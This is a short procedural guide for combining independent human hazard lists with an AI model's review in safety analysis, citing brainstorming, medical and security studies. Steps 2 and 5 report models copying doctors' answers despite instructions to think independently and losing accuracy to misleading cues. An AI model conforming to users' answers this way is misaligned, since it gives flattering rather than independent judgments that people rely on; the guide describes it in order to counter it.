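Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence below on a real safety analysis. Each step rests on the evidence for that step.

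1. Each analyst writes down hazards alone, before anyone opens the second list. Pooled individual lists beat groups in the brainstorming experiments, and people who started alone in the study by Qin and colleagues produced ideas that were less like the model's. The team then holds its usual meeting and saves a dated copy of the result.

2. The second source works without seeing that list. A model should get a fresh session, since the models in the medical studies copied doctors' answers even when told to think independently. It should also get more than the team's diagram, such as incident reports and complaints. The two warfarin workshops shared a diagram and missed the same problems outside it.

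3. One analyst who knows the system merges the lists, marks the duplicates and sorts the remaining candidates by part of the system. Doing this before the meeting brings the cost in the example down from 3.5 to 1.3 person-hours per new hazard. The time for it should be additional to the time for the search, because the developers who started from GPT-4's review saved none.

4. The team discusses the new and doubtful candidates in short sessions. It doesn't remove any of its own hazards merely because the model failed to list them. The doctors who revised their answers last agreed with the AI most, and one security tester stopped work because a model saw no way forward.

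5. Only then does the model see the merged list and look for gaps. It should go through the system part by part, writing down what could go wrong with each before checking the list, as in the two-step method that caught some omissions in medical notes. The request should say that the team is unsure of its list. In the tests by Lopez and colleagues, explicit signals of uncertainty recovered the accuracy that three models had lost to a misleading one.

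6. The worksheet records who or what first suggested each hazard, and why the team rejected the candidates it rejected. After a few projects, the organisation can count the valid hazards that each source alone supplied and put measured numbers in place of Siddique's assumed ones.
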